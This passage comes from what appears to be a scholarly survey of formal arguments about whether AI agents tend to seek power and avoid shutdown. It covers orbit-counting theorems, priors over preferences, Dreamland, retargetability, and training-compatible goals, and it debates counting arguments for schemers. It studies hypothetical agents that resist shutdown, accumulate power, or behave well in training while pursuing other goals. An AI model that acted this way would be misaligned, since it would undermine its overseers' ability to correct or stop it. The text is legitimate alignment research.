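Gallow bases his negative verdict on decisions in which random desires don't favour most of the goals on Bostrom's list. Tarsney would agree that such decisions exist. But Bostrom claimed only that convergence holds in a wide range of situations, so exceptions refute him only if they are common. Gallow acknowledges that he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so his results can't establish how common the exceptions are.

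Tarsney is most confident that agents have an incentive to seek power when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Their chance of success matters a great deal because, as Gallow and Thorstad both emphasise, power can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Suppose an agent can choose among ten worlds if it doesn't seek power. If it seeks power and succeeds, it can choose among 100 other worlds, but if it fails, it gets one further world with no choice. If each world's utility is drawn from the same bell curve, about 84% of agents seek power when the chance of success is 90%, but only a little over a third do when it is 50%.

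## The choice of prior over preferences

The figure of 84% for agents that seek power at good odds assumes that every world's utility comes from the same bell curve, and any figure of this kind needs a similar assumption. An orbit has finitely many members, so we can count the share that favours power. But if two thirds of an orbit favour staying on, an agent from that orbit has a two-thirds chance of favouring it only if all the members are equally likely. There are also infinitely many orbits, and if the share differs between them, the overall probability depends on how likely each orbit is. A prior over preferences supplies these weights.

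### The circle of coherent orderings

A utility function assigns a number to each of the outcomes S, A and B from the shutdown example, so we can plot it as a point in three-dimensional space. Many points represent the same ordering, because adding a constant to all three numbers or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no preference. We can keep one point for each ordering by subtracting the average from all three numbers, so that they add up to 0, and then rescaling them so that their squares add up to 1. The remaining points form a circle. It includes every coherent ordering except total indifference, whose three numbers are all 0 after the subtraction and stay 0 however we rescale them.

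Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, studied this space for voting theory, where the outcomes are candidates. With four outcomes, the circle becomes the surface of a sphere, and each additional outcome adds a dimension.

Each of the six strict rankings of S, A and B occupies an arc covering a sixth of the circle. An ordering's position within its arc depends on *m*, the utility of the middle outcome on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The two worse outcomes tie at one end of the arc, where *m* is 0, and the two better outcomes tie at the other end, where *m* is 1. Relabelling the outcomes moves an ordering to another arc without changing *m*, so an orbit normally has six points, one in each arc.

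A permutation-symmetric prior has to treat the six arcs alike, but it can have any distribution of *m*. Two familiar priors differ in this respect:

- If the three utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability spreads evenly around the circle. Gallow makes this assumption when he supposes that desires are "sampled normally".
- If they are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every value of *m* is equally likely. Equal steps in *m* don't cover equal lengths of the circle, so this prior is a third denser at the ends of each arc than in the middle.

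The normal and uniform priors differ little in practice. There is a 54% probability that *m* lies between ¼ and ¾ under the normal prior, and a 50% probability under the uniform one. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give no reason to prefer either, and infinitely many other priors are just as symmetric.

Durand and colleagues looked for a reason to choose one prior over the others. They put two conditions on the distance between orderings. Relabelling the outcomes must leave distances unchanged, and the shortest path between two orderings must preserve every preference they share. They motivate the second condition by imagining Betty gradually persuading Alice to adopt her preferences. If they rank two lotteries the same way at the start, Alice shouldn't have to change her mind about them and then change it back. With four or more outcomes, Durand and colleagues prove that only the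 ordinary distance along the surface of the sphere meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. Spreading probability evenly over the sphere then gives the same prior as independent normal utilities. With three outcomes, a distance based on *m* also meets the conditions, and spreading probability evenly according to that distance gives the same prior as independent uniform utilities.

This is a good argument for the normal prior as a neutral reference, which is all that Durand and colleagues want. They say they aren't trying to describe real preferences, and suggest checking where real populations differ from the even distribution. Total indifference has to be treated separately because no point on the sphere represents it. Durand and colleagues think zero is a natural probability for it in a theoretical model, and it also has probability zero under Tarsney's conditions.

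### A gamble that symmetry does not settle

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to S for certain, or stay on and get A or B with equal probability, with no say in which. It prefers the gamble if the average utility of A and B is higher than that of S. How often this happens depends on the prior:

| Prior | Probability that the gamble is better |
|---|---|
| One outcome, chosen at random, is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1 | 1/3 |
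| One outcome, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0 | 2/3 |
| Any prior that meets Gallow's conditions | 1/2 |

In the first row, the gamble is better only when S is the bad outcome, because otherwise S is worth 1 and the gamble is worth ½. In the second row, S is better only when it is the good outcome. Both priors are permutation-symmetric, but they give opposite answers.

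The value of *m* explains the disagreement. Agents that rank S last prefer the gamble, and agents that rank it first prefer shutdown. Agents that rank S in the middle prefer the gamble if *m* is below ½. Under a permutation-symmetric prior without ties, each of these groups has probability 1/3, so

P(gamble is better) = 1/3 + 1/3 × P(*m* < ½)

This can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. Gallow's conditions fix it at 1/2 because they make a utility function as likely as its reflection about the mean. Reflection moves an ordering to the opposite side of the circle and changes *m* to 1 − *m*. Relabelling leaves *m* unchanged, so it can have the same effect only when *m* is 1/2.

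Independence alone doesn't make the probability 1/2. If the utilities are independent draws from an exponential distribution, where small values are common and large ones rare, the gamble is better with probability 5/9. To get 1/2, we need a reason to think that agents with one very good outcome are as common as agents with one very bad outcome. Ignorance about which outcome an agent likes doesn't seem to give us that reason, so Tarsney leaves such assumptions out.

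The original shutdown example is less sensitive to the prior. An agent that stays on in that example can choose between A and B, so all that matters is which outcome is best. The two-thirds majority doesn't depend on *m*, as long as agents toss a coin when their options tie.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

The same two kinds of agent appear in Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choice under every prior that meets his conditions, which he calls Proposition 5. The proof compares the ability to rule out one of three outcomes, leaving an equal chance of the other two, with the ability to raise one outcome's probability to 3/5. Agents that dislike only one outcome prefer ruling out, and agents that like only one prefer raising. The argument then runs:

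1. A complete ranking must put one of the abilities at least as high as the other.
2. If it puts ruling out at least as high, choose a prior under which nearly all agents like only one outcome. Nearly all of them choose raising.
3. If it puts raising at least as high, choose a prior under which nearly all agents dislike only one outcome. Nearly all of them choose ruling out.

Tarsney's regularity condition rules out a prior consisting only of these agents, but it allows one that puts 99% of its probability very close to one of the two kinds and spreads the remaining 1% over everything else. For both kinds, the better ability is ahead by at least 1/10, so small changes to the utilities don't affect the choice.

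The same proof works with more outcomes. With ten outcomes, agents that dislike only one get 1 from ruling it out and 11/12 from raising the chance of one of the others. Agents that like only one get 1/9 from ruling out an outcome and 1/4 from raising the chance of one. Tarsney calls the first kind, who mainly want protection from a few disasters, "easy to please", and the second kind, who want a better chance of a few successes, "hard to please".

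Tarsney considers a numerical measure that might have provided a complete ranking. For every set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability the agent can give to that set, then averages these probabilities. With three outcomes, ruling out scores about 0.69 and raising scores 0.65. The measure therefore makes the wrong prediction for a population that is hard to please. Turner and colleagues' POWER avoids this problem only because its values change with the prior.

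Ruling out is better whenever *m* is above 1/3. This has probability 68% with independent normal utilities and two thirds with uniform ones. The extreme priors in the proof show that symmetry alone isn't enough, but the priors people actually use may still agree.

Adding the reflection condition to permutation symmetry would settle this pair of abilities, because every agent with *m* below 1/3 would have an equally likely partner with *m* above 2/3. It would not settle every pair. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can have either of these abilities:

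- It can pick two outcomes and get an equal chance of each.
- It can give one outcome a probability of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others.

An agent with utilities 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets 1 from the first ability and 0.8 from the second. An agent with utilities 1, ½, ½ and 0 gets 0.75 from the first and 0.8 from the second. Reflection turns each kind of agent into another of the same kind, so a prior that is symmetric under reflection can still make either kind much more common than the other. Tarsney similarly contrasts agents whose utilities cluster at two extremes with agents that are nearly indifferent among most outcomes.

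### Dreamland

A permutation-symmetric prior also depends on how we divide the possibilities into outcomes. Thorstad shows this by modifying Turner and colleagues' environment, which has two rooms and a shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each correspond to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

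If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions, in the orbit sense, favour Dreamland over each room. The reasoning used to argue that most agents avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most agents would choose to stay in Dreamland forever.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. A defender of the theorem could accept that most advanced agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because engineers could build a Dreamland and tell their machines about it. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he points out that it gives up the style of counting that led to the original conclusion. If a hundred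 harmless states can count as roughly one, we can infer little from shutdown being a single state.

The best reply is to take the second option and change the prior. Goals tend to give similar outcomes similar utilities, so the utilities of Dreamland's states should be correlated. Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of 100 states inside Dreamland or ten outside it. Each state's utility comes from the same bell curve, and the utilities outside are independent. The proportion of agents that enter Dreamland then depends on the correlation between the utilities inside:

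| Correlation inside Dreamland | Share of agents that enter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | about 60% |
| 0.9 | about 25% |
| 1 | 9% |

If the correlation is 0, all 110 states are equally likely to be best, but if it is 1, Dreamland is in effect a single state among eleven. A defender who thinks the correlation is close to 1 can therefore still conclude that most agents avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

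But this reply assumes that, by the standards of most goals, the things a machine could do in the outside world differ more than the things it could do in Dreamland. The theorem doesn't show this. The assumption is plausible for goals about the physical world, but less so for a machine that cares about its own computations, which might find a great deal of variety in Dreamland. Thorstad is therefore right that symmetry alone can't establish the conclusion, although the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

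### Priors that favour some outcomes

Anyone who knows something about an agent's goals has a reason to use an asymmetric prior. Durand and colleagues describe one for the space of orderings, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which concentrates probability around a chosen ordering. Its density is proportional to e^(κ cos θ), where θ is the angle between an ordering and the chosen one. A larger κ makes the distribution more concentrated, and κ = 0 makes it uniform.

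Suppose we centre this prior on the ordering that puts S first and treats A and B as equally bad. The agent can shut down, or stay on and choose between A and B. It shuts down with probability 33% if κ is 0, 61% if κ is 1, and 90% if κ is 3. At κ = 1, orderings near the centre are only about seven times as likely as those on the opposite side of the circle. Fairly weak evidence that designers have made an agent willing to shut down can therefore reverse the two-thirds majority for staying on.

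Turner's theorems do cover priors like this, but they may not help. They imply that among all the relabelled versions of any prior, at least as many favour power as favour the alternative. Here the three versions are centred on S, A and B, and two of them favour staying on. That would matter to someone who knew only that the designers had aimed at one of the three outcomes, but someone who knew they had aimed at S could ignore the other two versions.

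Rohin Shah makes the same point about a shopper who can go to a local store for books or video games, or to a supermarket for food, plants, tools and so on. Every goal that favours the local store has a relabelled version that favours the supermarket. But if we know that the shopper likes books and doesn't care much about food, a version that swaps books with food is very unlikely.

### Simplicity priors

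In 2021, Turner argued that a prior favouring simple utility functions cannot give power-seeking a negligible probability in the environments his theorems cover. Such a prior makes the probability of a utility function *u* proportional to 2^(−K(*u*)), where K(*u*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *u*, so each additional bit halves the probability.

1. Suppose that some relabelling φ turns every function that favours the less powerful option into one that favours the more powerful option.
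2. A program can compute the relabelled function by first relabelling the outcome and then running the shortest program for *u*. Let *c* be the number of extra bits this takes.
3. The relabelled function is therefore at least 2^(−*c*) times as probable as *u*.
4. No two functions have the same relabelled version, so we can add up the probabilities:

P(favours power) ≥ 2^(−*c*) × P(favours the alternative)

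For example, a program for a goal that rewards candy needs only a short addition to reward chocolate instead.

The bound can be extremely weak. If the relabelling takes 10 extra bits, power-seeking goals might still be only about a thousandth as probable as the alternative. With 20 bits they might be about a millionth as probable, and with 100 bits about 10⁻³⁰. The first version of the argument used the same *c* for every environment, on the grounds that a short program could find a suitable relabelling by brute force. A commenter later pointed out that this program would need a description of the environment, whose length adds to *c*. The bound is therefore weaker for complicated environments, which are the ones people worry about.

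Turner gave two reasons to think that the true probability is much higher than the bound. First, many different relabellings may turn a harmless goal into a power-seeking one, and each adds to the probability. Second, some power-seeking goals may be simple in their own right, rather than modified versions of harmless ones. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows how much higher the probability is.

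The argument doesn't show that power-seeking goals are more probable than the others. If φ is a swap, applying it again turns the relabelled goals back into the originals, so the originals are also at least 2^(−*c*) times as probable as their partners. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Turner notes that some languages could make harmless goals especially short. The simplest function is probably a constant one, which ranks all outcomes equally and makes every action optimal. A simplicity prior might therefore give substantial weight to the one ordering that Tarsney's conditions rule out.

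### Goals that depend on a few features

Turner later questioned whether all relabellings are realistic. People usually specify goals in terms of things they can measure, such as touchdowns in football or dots eaten in Pac-Man. Most relabelled versions of these goals would give unrelated rewards to trillions of states, and nobody could write them down. A more realistic prior might include only utility functions that are linear in a few features:

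*u*(*s*) = α₁*f*₁(*s*) + α₂*f*₂(*s*) + … + α_d*f*_d(*s*)

Here *f*₁(*s*) is the amount of the first feature in state *s*, α₁ is the weight the agent gives it, and *d* is the number of features. Requiring this form greatly shrinks the space of preferences. If only one feature matters, then however many states there are, the only coherent orderings besides total indifference are preferring more of it and preferring less.

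Relabelling the features can give a different-sized majority from relabelling the states. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left and finish on a triangle or a blank space, or go right and finish on a circle, a star or a blank space. It cares only about shapes, and a blank space is worth 0. If the three shapes have different weights and at least one weight is positive, going right is better in two thirds of the orbit. Counting final states instead gives three fifths, because three of the five are on the right.

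The majority can also shrink. Suppose utility depends only on two features, whether the agent is alive and whether it is dead. Swapping their weights turns every agent that wants to survive into one that wants to die, so the split is even. Turner contrasts this with counting states in the same environment, which might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more.

In other cases, no majority holds across all orbits. Suppose the features are an agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). The agent goes left if both weights are negative and right if both are positive, and swapping the weights changes neither choice, so the orbit theorems don't apply. They still apply to a restricted set of goals if relabelling any plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options always produces another plausible goal.

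The signs of the weights matter just as much for resources. Suppose a strategy game rewards an agent according to how much of each of three resources it has at the end. The agent will gather resources with positive weights and try to get rid of those with negative weights. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, seven eighths of agents want to gather at least one resource. That share rises to 100% if designers use only positive weights and falls to zero if they use only negative ones.

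Even the last case may not rule out power-seeking. A commenter suggested that an agent trying to run down its resources in a competitive game might first attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games but said it wouldn't in standard StarCraft, where a player starts with few enough resources to spend them at once.

### The dispute over indifference

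Permutation-symmetric priors are an application of the principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle has a well-known problem, which *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, so that the triangle's corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

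- If we pick the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle, it is 1/4.

All three methods seem to treat the possibilities equally. The post argues that counting the goals an AI might have raises the same problem, because the answer depends on how we describe the space of goals. The choice between uniform and normal utilities is a mild example, and Dreamland is a more serious one.

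In 2024, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope applied this kind of criticism to a different counting argument, which concludes that training will tend to produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. According to that argument, there are "more" schemers because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one.

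Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. Neural networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learn to add. Yet there are 100 million possible problems, and nearly all the functions that get the 992 examples right give wrong answers to most of the rest. By the same logic, a network should almost certainly memorise its examples and fail on new problems. An inability to represent the bad functions cannot explain the networks' success, because other researchers had deliberately trained networks that fit their examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

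Belrose and Pope concluded that the principle of indifference is invalid, and that the argument for schemers fails without it. They also considered a restricted version of the principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. This version might save the argument if a machine's goals were a separate component that explained everything it did. But they think a goal is a way to summarise patterns in behaviour, so counting goals has no special status. Belrose told critics that this second argument is only for people who want to keep some form of indifference.

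Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they had criticised, replied that the example about addition proves less than it seems to. He argued that someone who knew nothing about how neural networks behave should have given memorisation a substantial probability, even if they knew about the problems with indifference. The experiments then showed that training has a strong bias against memorisation. On this view, counting gives a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, and its failure in one case doesn't show that it was irrational. Another reader pointed out that Carlsmith had already warned against applying indifference without considering how training selects networks.

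Carlsmith's reply convincingly defends taking a possibility seriously. It gives much less support for turning a share such as 99% into 99% confidence, because that requires a reason to think that the count and the actual process agree. Belrose and Pope's criticism therefore applies to premise 3 of the argument about power, which treats an agent's preferences like a draw from the possible ones. It doesn't affect premise 2 if that premise claims only that most members of every orbit favour some option, because that is a fact about the orbits whatever anyone believes about real agents.

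A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* went further, arguing that although we may not know the right way to describe the space of possible minds, friendly goals occupy a tiny part of it under almost any description unless we deliberately build them in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness, and gave an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs on such animals. The author accepted that a count gives some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems.

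## Agents that learn or choose imperfectly

Most of the counts so far assume that an agent always picks the best option by its own standard. Real agents make mistakes, settle for results that are good enough, and learn from limited experience. Turner and Tadepalli found that many procedures that don't maximise anything have the same tendency towards survival and power, because they meet a condition called retargetability.

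### Retargetability

A decision procedure takes a parameter and produces a choice, or a probability for each choice. An expected-utility maximiser's parameter is its utility function, and a training process's parameter might be the reward function the engineers picked. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some relabelling turns every parameter setting that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B.

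A Pac-Man player that maximises utility is retargetable from death to survival, because if it would choose death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry instead. A player that chooses death whatever its utilities are is not retargetable.

One relabelling of this kind guarantees that B never loses the vote in any orbit. To guarantee a larger majority, we need several relabellings, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions:

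1. Each of them turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are all ones that the procedure could actually have.
3. Two different relabellings never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

The proof is a count. Suppose that *a* settings in some orbit favour A and *b* settings favour B. Each relabelling turns the *a* settings into *a* different settings that favour B, since we can always undo a relabelling. By the third condition, the *n* groups we get this way don't overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least *n* × *a* settings that favour B, so *b* ≥ *na*, and

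*b*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1)

One relabelling guarantees a share of one half, and the share grows with *n* as in the earlier formula *k*/(*k* + 1). This is a share of the settings that favour one side or the other, excluding ties.

If B contains *n* separate copies of A, swapping A with each copy in turn usually gives the *n* relabellings. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of this conjecture in terms of copies.

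### Rules that fall short of maximising

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for any decision rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, even if the rule doesn't always choose the best option. The table applies four such rules to Pac-Man, where death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. It shows how many of the six orderings in the orbit make each outcome more likely.

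| Rule | Survival | Death | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Draw an outcome at random twice and keep the better one | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last rule is satisficing, which means accepting anything above a threshold. If death is worth 0, only the two fruits meet the threshold, so the player survives. Otherwise death and one fruit meet it, and the player is equally likely to choose either. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the orbit strictly favours survival under each rule they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer show one third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because no member of the orbit favours death.

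The average chance of survival across the orbit is two thirds under all four rules, as it was for the Boltzmann-rational player.

An agent that always chooses the lowest utility is coherent, since minimising *u* is the same as maximising −*u*. The satisficer is a better test because it violates independence. With a threshold of 3, it is indifferent between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 5, since both pass. If a fair coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or an outcome worth 0, the two gambles have expected utilities of 5 and 2.5. Only the first passes, so the satisficer always takes it, although independence requires it to stay indifferent.

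A procedure needn't use utilities. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The player dies if it is 1 and survives if it is any of the other five numbers.

### Why coherence is not needed

The satisficer and the numbered dial tend to survive because more of their settings lead to survival than to death, which is much the same reason that a coherent maximiser tends to survive. So even where most coherent preferences favour power, that majority depends on whether changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choice and on how many of the available outcomes require power, rather than on coherence.

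The argument about future machines therefore depends less on premise 1. Even if advanced agents violate independence, they may still tend to seek power.

However, the result depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the parameter gives each action a value, only one fifth of the settings in an orbit with distinct values make the player go down, so most settings lead to death. If the parameter instead gives each final outcome a value, and survival leads to many more outcomes, most settings lead to survival. Both procedures are retargetable, but they tend to produce opposite results.

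Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful to engineers, who usually want to direct a system towards a result. This is similar to the earlier finding that most preferences can stop favoring power when they are over complete histories, which include the agent's actions.

### Learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to discuss agents that learn. The player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the designers reward it according to what it carries at the end. The parameter is now the list of four item values, and the decision procedure is the whole training algorithm, which takes these values and produces a trained player. They ask whether the trained player leaves the first room.

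The answer depends on how well the algorithm explores:

- DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, is too poor at exploring to train a player that leaves the room, whatever the items are worth. It is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.
- Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three neighbouring rooms. The first room contains a key, and the others add a sword. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values makes the algorithm train a player that goes to get the sword.
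- Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, can probably explore the entire level, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

The argument about the better algorithm assumes that every item has a different positive value, and it understates the result for a very good learner. The swap matters only for players that settle for one item. A player that can carry both should leave the room under *any* positive values, since a key and a sword are worth more than a key alone.

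Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training algorithms improve, they generally become more retargetable. For instance, a player rewarded only for being in the starting position learns to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm produces nothing useful, while a strong one produces a player that finishes the game. On this view, a weak agent may fail to resist shutdown only because it can't learn how.

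This seems right about ability. An agent can't pursue power by methods it can't learn, so the good behaviour of weak agents is poor evidence about strong ones. But if engineers can redirect an algorithm towards power, they can often redirect it away from power too. The theorem counts all the settings in an orbit, so it doesn't account for engineers choosing one on purpose.

### Goals compatible with training

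Training also restricts the goals an agent is likely to end up with. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the tendency to avoid shutdown remains under this restriction. They define the **training-compatible goal set** as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. This set includes the reward function the engineers used, and usually others.

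Researchers trained agents to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down gives it the reward for the shutdown state once. If it stays on, it can reach various *recurrent* states, meaning states it can keep returning to. It visited none of these states in training, and no reward is negative.

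Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9, and the agent can go straight to a certain recurrent state and stay there. Measured from the next step, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10. The proof then works as follows:

1. Take a compatible goal that favours shutdown. For example, let the shutdown state have a reward of 20 and the recurrent state a reward of 1. Shutdown is worth 20 and staying on is worth 10.
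2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth 1 and staying on is worth 200, so the new goal favours staying on.
3. The swap changes only the rewards of states the agent never visited. Its behaviour in training is still optimal, so the new goal is also compatible with training.
4. Repeat this for each recurrent state. Each swap moves the high reward to a different place, so the new goals are all different.

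If *n* recurrent states qualify, avoiding shutdown is no worse than shutting down under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals. With nine such states, and ignoring ties, an agent with a randomly chosen compatible goal would avoid shutdown with a probability of about 90% or more.

A state qualifies only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one visit at the time of shutdown. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent reaches it no more than 21 steps after it could have shut down. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 458 steps. More patient agents can therefore use more states, which raises the guaranteed share.

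### Where the assumptions could fail

*The Veto Variable* (2026) says this result is still an idealisation, because it replaces the assumption of optimality with one about compatibility with training. Krakovna and Kramar list their main simplifications and want future work to relax them.

They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. A typical goal of this kind gives arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states, but the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. The example is good evidence that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but it counts against the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Thorstad (2026) similarly objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one.

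The swap can fail if the agent receives a negative reward at every step it stays on. Suppose shutdown gives a one-time reward of −1 and the recurrent state gives −0.5 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying on gives a discounted total of −5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown gives −0.5 and staying on gives a total of −10, so the agent still shuts down. Designers might give an agent a goal like this by penalizing it for using time or energy.

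The third step of the proof assumes that rewards in unvisited states can't affect what was optimal in training. This is true in CoinRun, because no route leads from a training level to a level with the coin elsewhere. But suppose the agent could have left its training task, worth 50, for the new state. Under the original goal, the new state is worth about 20, so staying is optimal. After the swap, it is worth about 200, so an agent with the new goal would have left during training, and the new goal isn't compatible.

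Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any familiar one. This assumption is less necessary, because the swaps work as long as the recurrent states themselves are unfamiliar. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with agents that don't resist shutdown and investigates how fragile this behaviour is in new situations.

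An impatient agent might prefer one immediate reward from shutdown to a stream of later ones. The model has finitely many states and actions, like the one in the 2021 theorems, but infinitely many possible reward functions. "Equally likely" therefore needs a definition, such as a uniform distribution over rewards between 0 and some maximum.

Finally, they assume that the agent has a goal and represent it as a reward function over states. Turner has come to doubt that reward functions describe trained agents well.

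### Turner's later reservations

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents trained with rewards don't necessarily want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner thinks training usually produces something else, because a reward reinforces whatever in the network led to it. Rewarding an agent for eating pizza, for example, might produce an agent that likes pizza, or one that just has a habit of eating it.

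A September 2023 note limits Turner's essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without building a model of its environment. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner's conclusion and thinks reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

In a footnote to a later version of the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues state that they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They say this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. In a 2023 note on the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner called the post's treatment of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic" but thought the 2022 paper's was more realistic.

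The 2021 theorems hold for any agent that maximises a reward function, including one that plans with its own utility function. But they don't show that training with a given reward produces such an agent. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of this problem because they assume that the agent learns some reward function, but not that it learns the one used in training.

The argument in the 2022 paper can apply even to a trained agent that has no goal. It treats the reward function as a setting on the training process, and requires only that changing the setting changes what the agent does. The difficulty is showing that a real training process responds to relabelling in the required way. Richard Ngo suggested that it might not, because neural networks might be much better at learning rules of conduct than at learning to plan for outcomes. If so, agents could do well on almost any reward function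 without developing instrumental goals.

### Making shutdown harder to retarget

Engineers might also remove the tendency deliberately. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The training encourages an agent to choose each possible game length equally often, and to collect as many coins as it can given that length. The trained agents came close to doing both.

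If a game can last two steps or five, an ideal agent of this type delays the end half the time. Changing the values of the coins changes which ones it collects, but not how often it delays the end. Its choice of coins is therefore retargetable but its choice between a shorter and a longer game is not, so the counting argument does not show that most coin values would lead it to favor staying on.

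Neutral agents do worse than maximisers when a longer life would be useful. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one, a maximiser gets 100 and the ideal neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, because the neutral agent chooses the short game half the time however many coins the long one offers.

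## Whether the count supports a forecast about actual agents

Premise 3 is that we can treat an agent's actual preferences like a draw from the possible ones. If so, a majority among possible preferences becomes a forecast about real machines. But there are three claims that such a majority might support:

- Power would help with most goals.
- Most agents would pursue power.
- Most agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

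Thorstad separates these claims and argues that the case for catastrophe needs the last one. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of certain instrumental goals that many agents are likely to pursue them, and his statement of instrumental convergence goes no further.

### Why useful things are not always worth pursuing

When people say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain power, they could mean that power would be useful to it or that it would be rational for the machine to pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. Similarly, a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since this would delay the delivery.

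Some people have suggested to Gallow that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent machine than for us. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability saves time and reduces the risk of failure whatever the agent wants. But greater ability doesn't reduce the drawbacks that come from an agent's other values. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

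The formal results show somewhat more than that power is useful. Turner and colleagues prove which actions tend to be optimal, and Tarsney shows what risks some agents would take for power. But in their models, an agent can object to the means by which it gains power only if the outcomes include those means.

Thorstad also points out that people differ in how far they pursue power. Most people pursue some money, many fewer would seriously harm others to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people, not only because they expect to fail.

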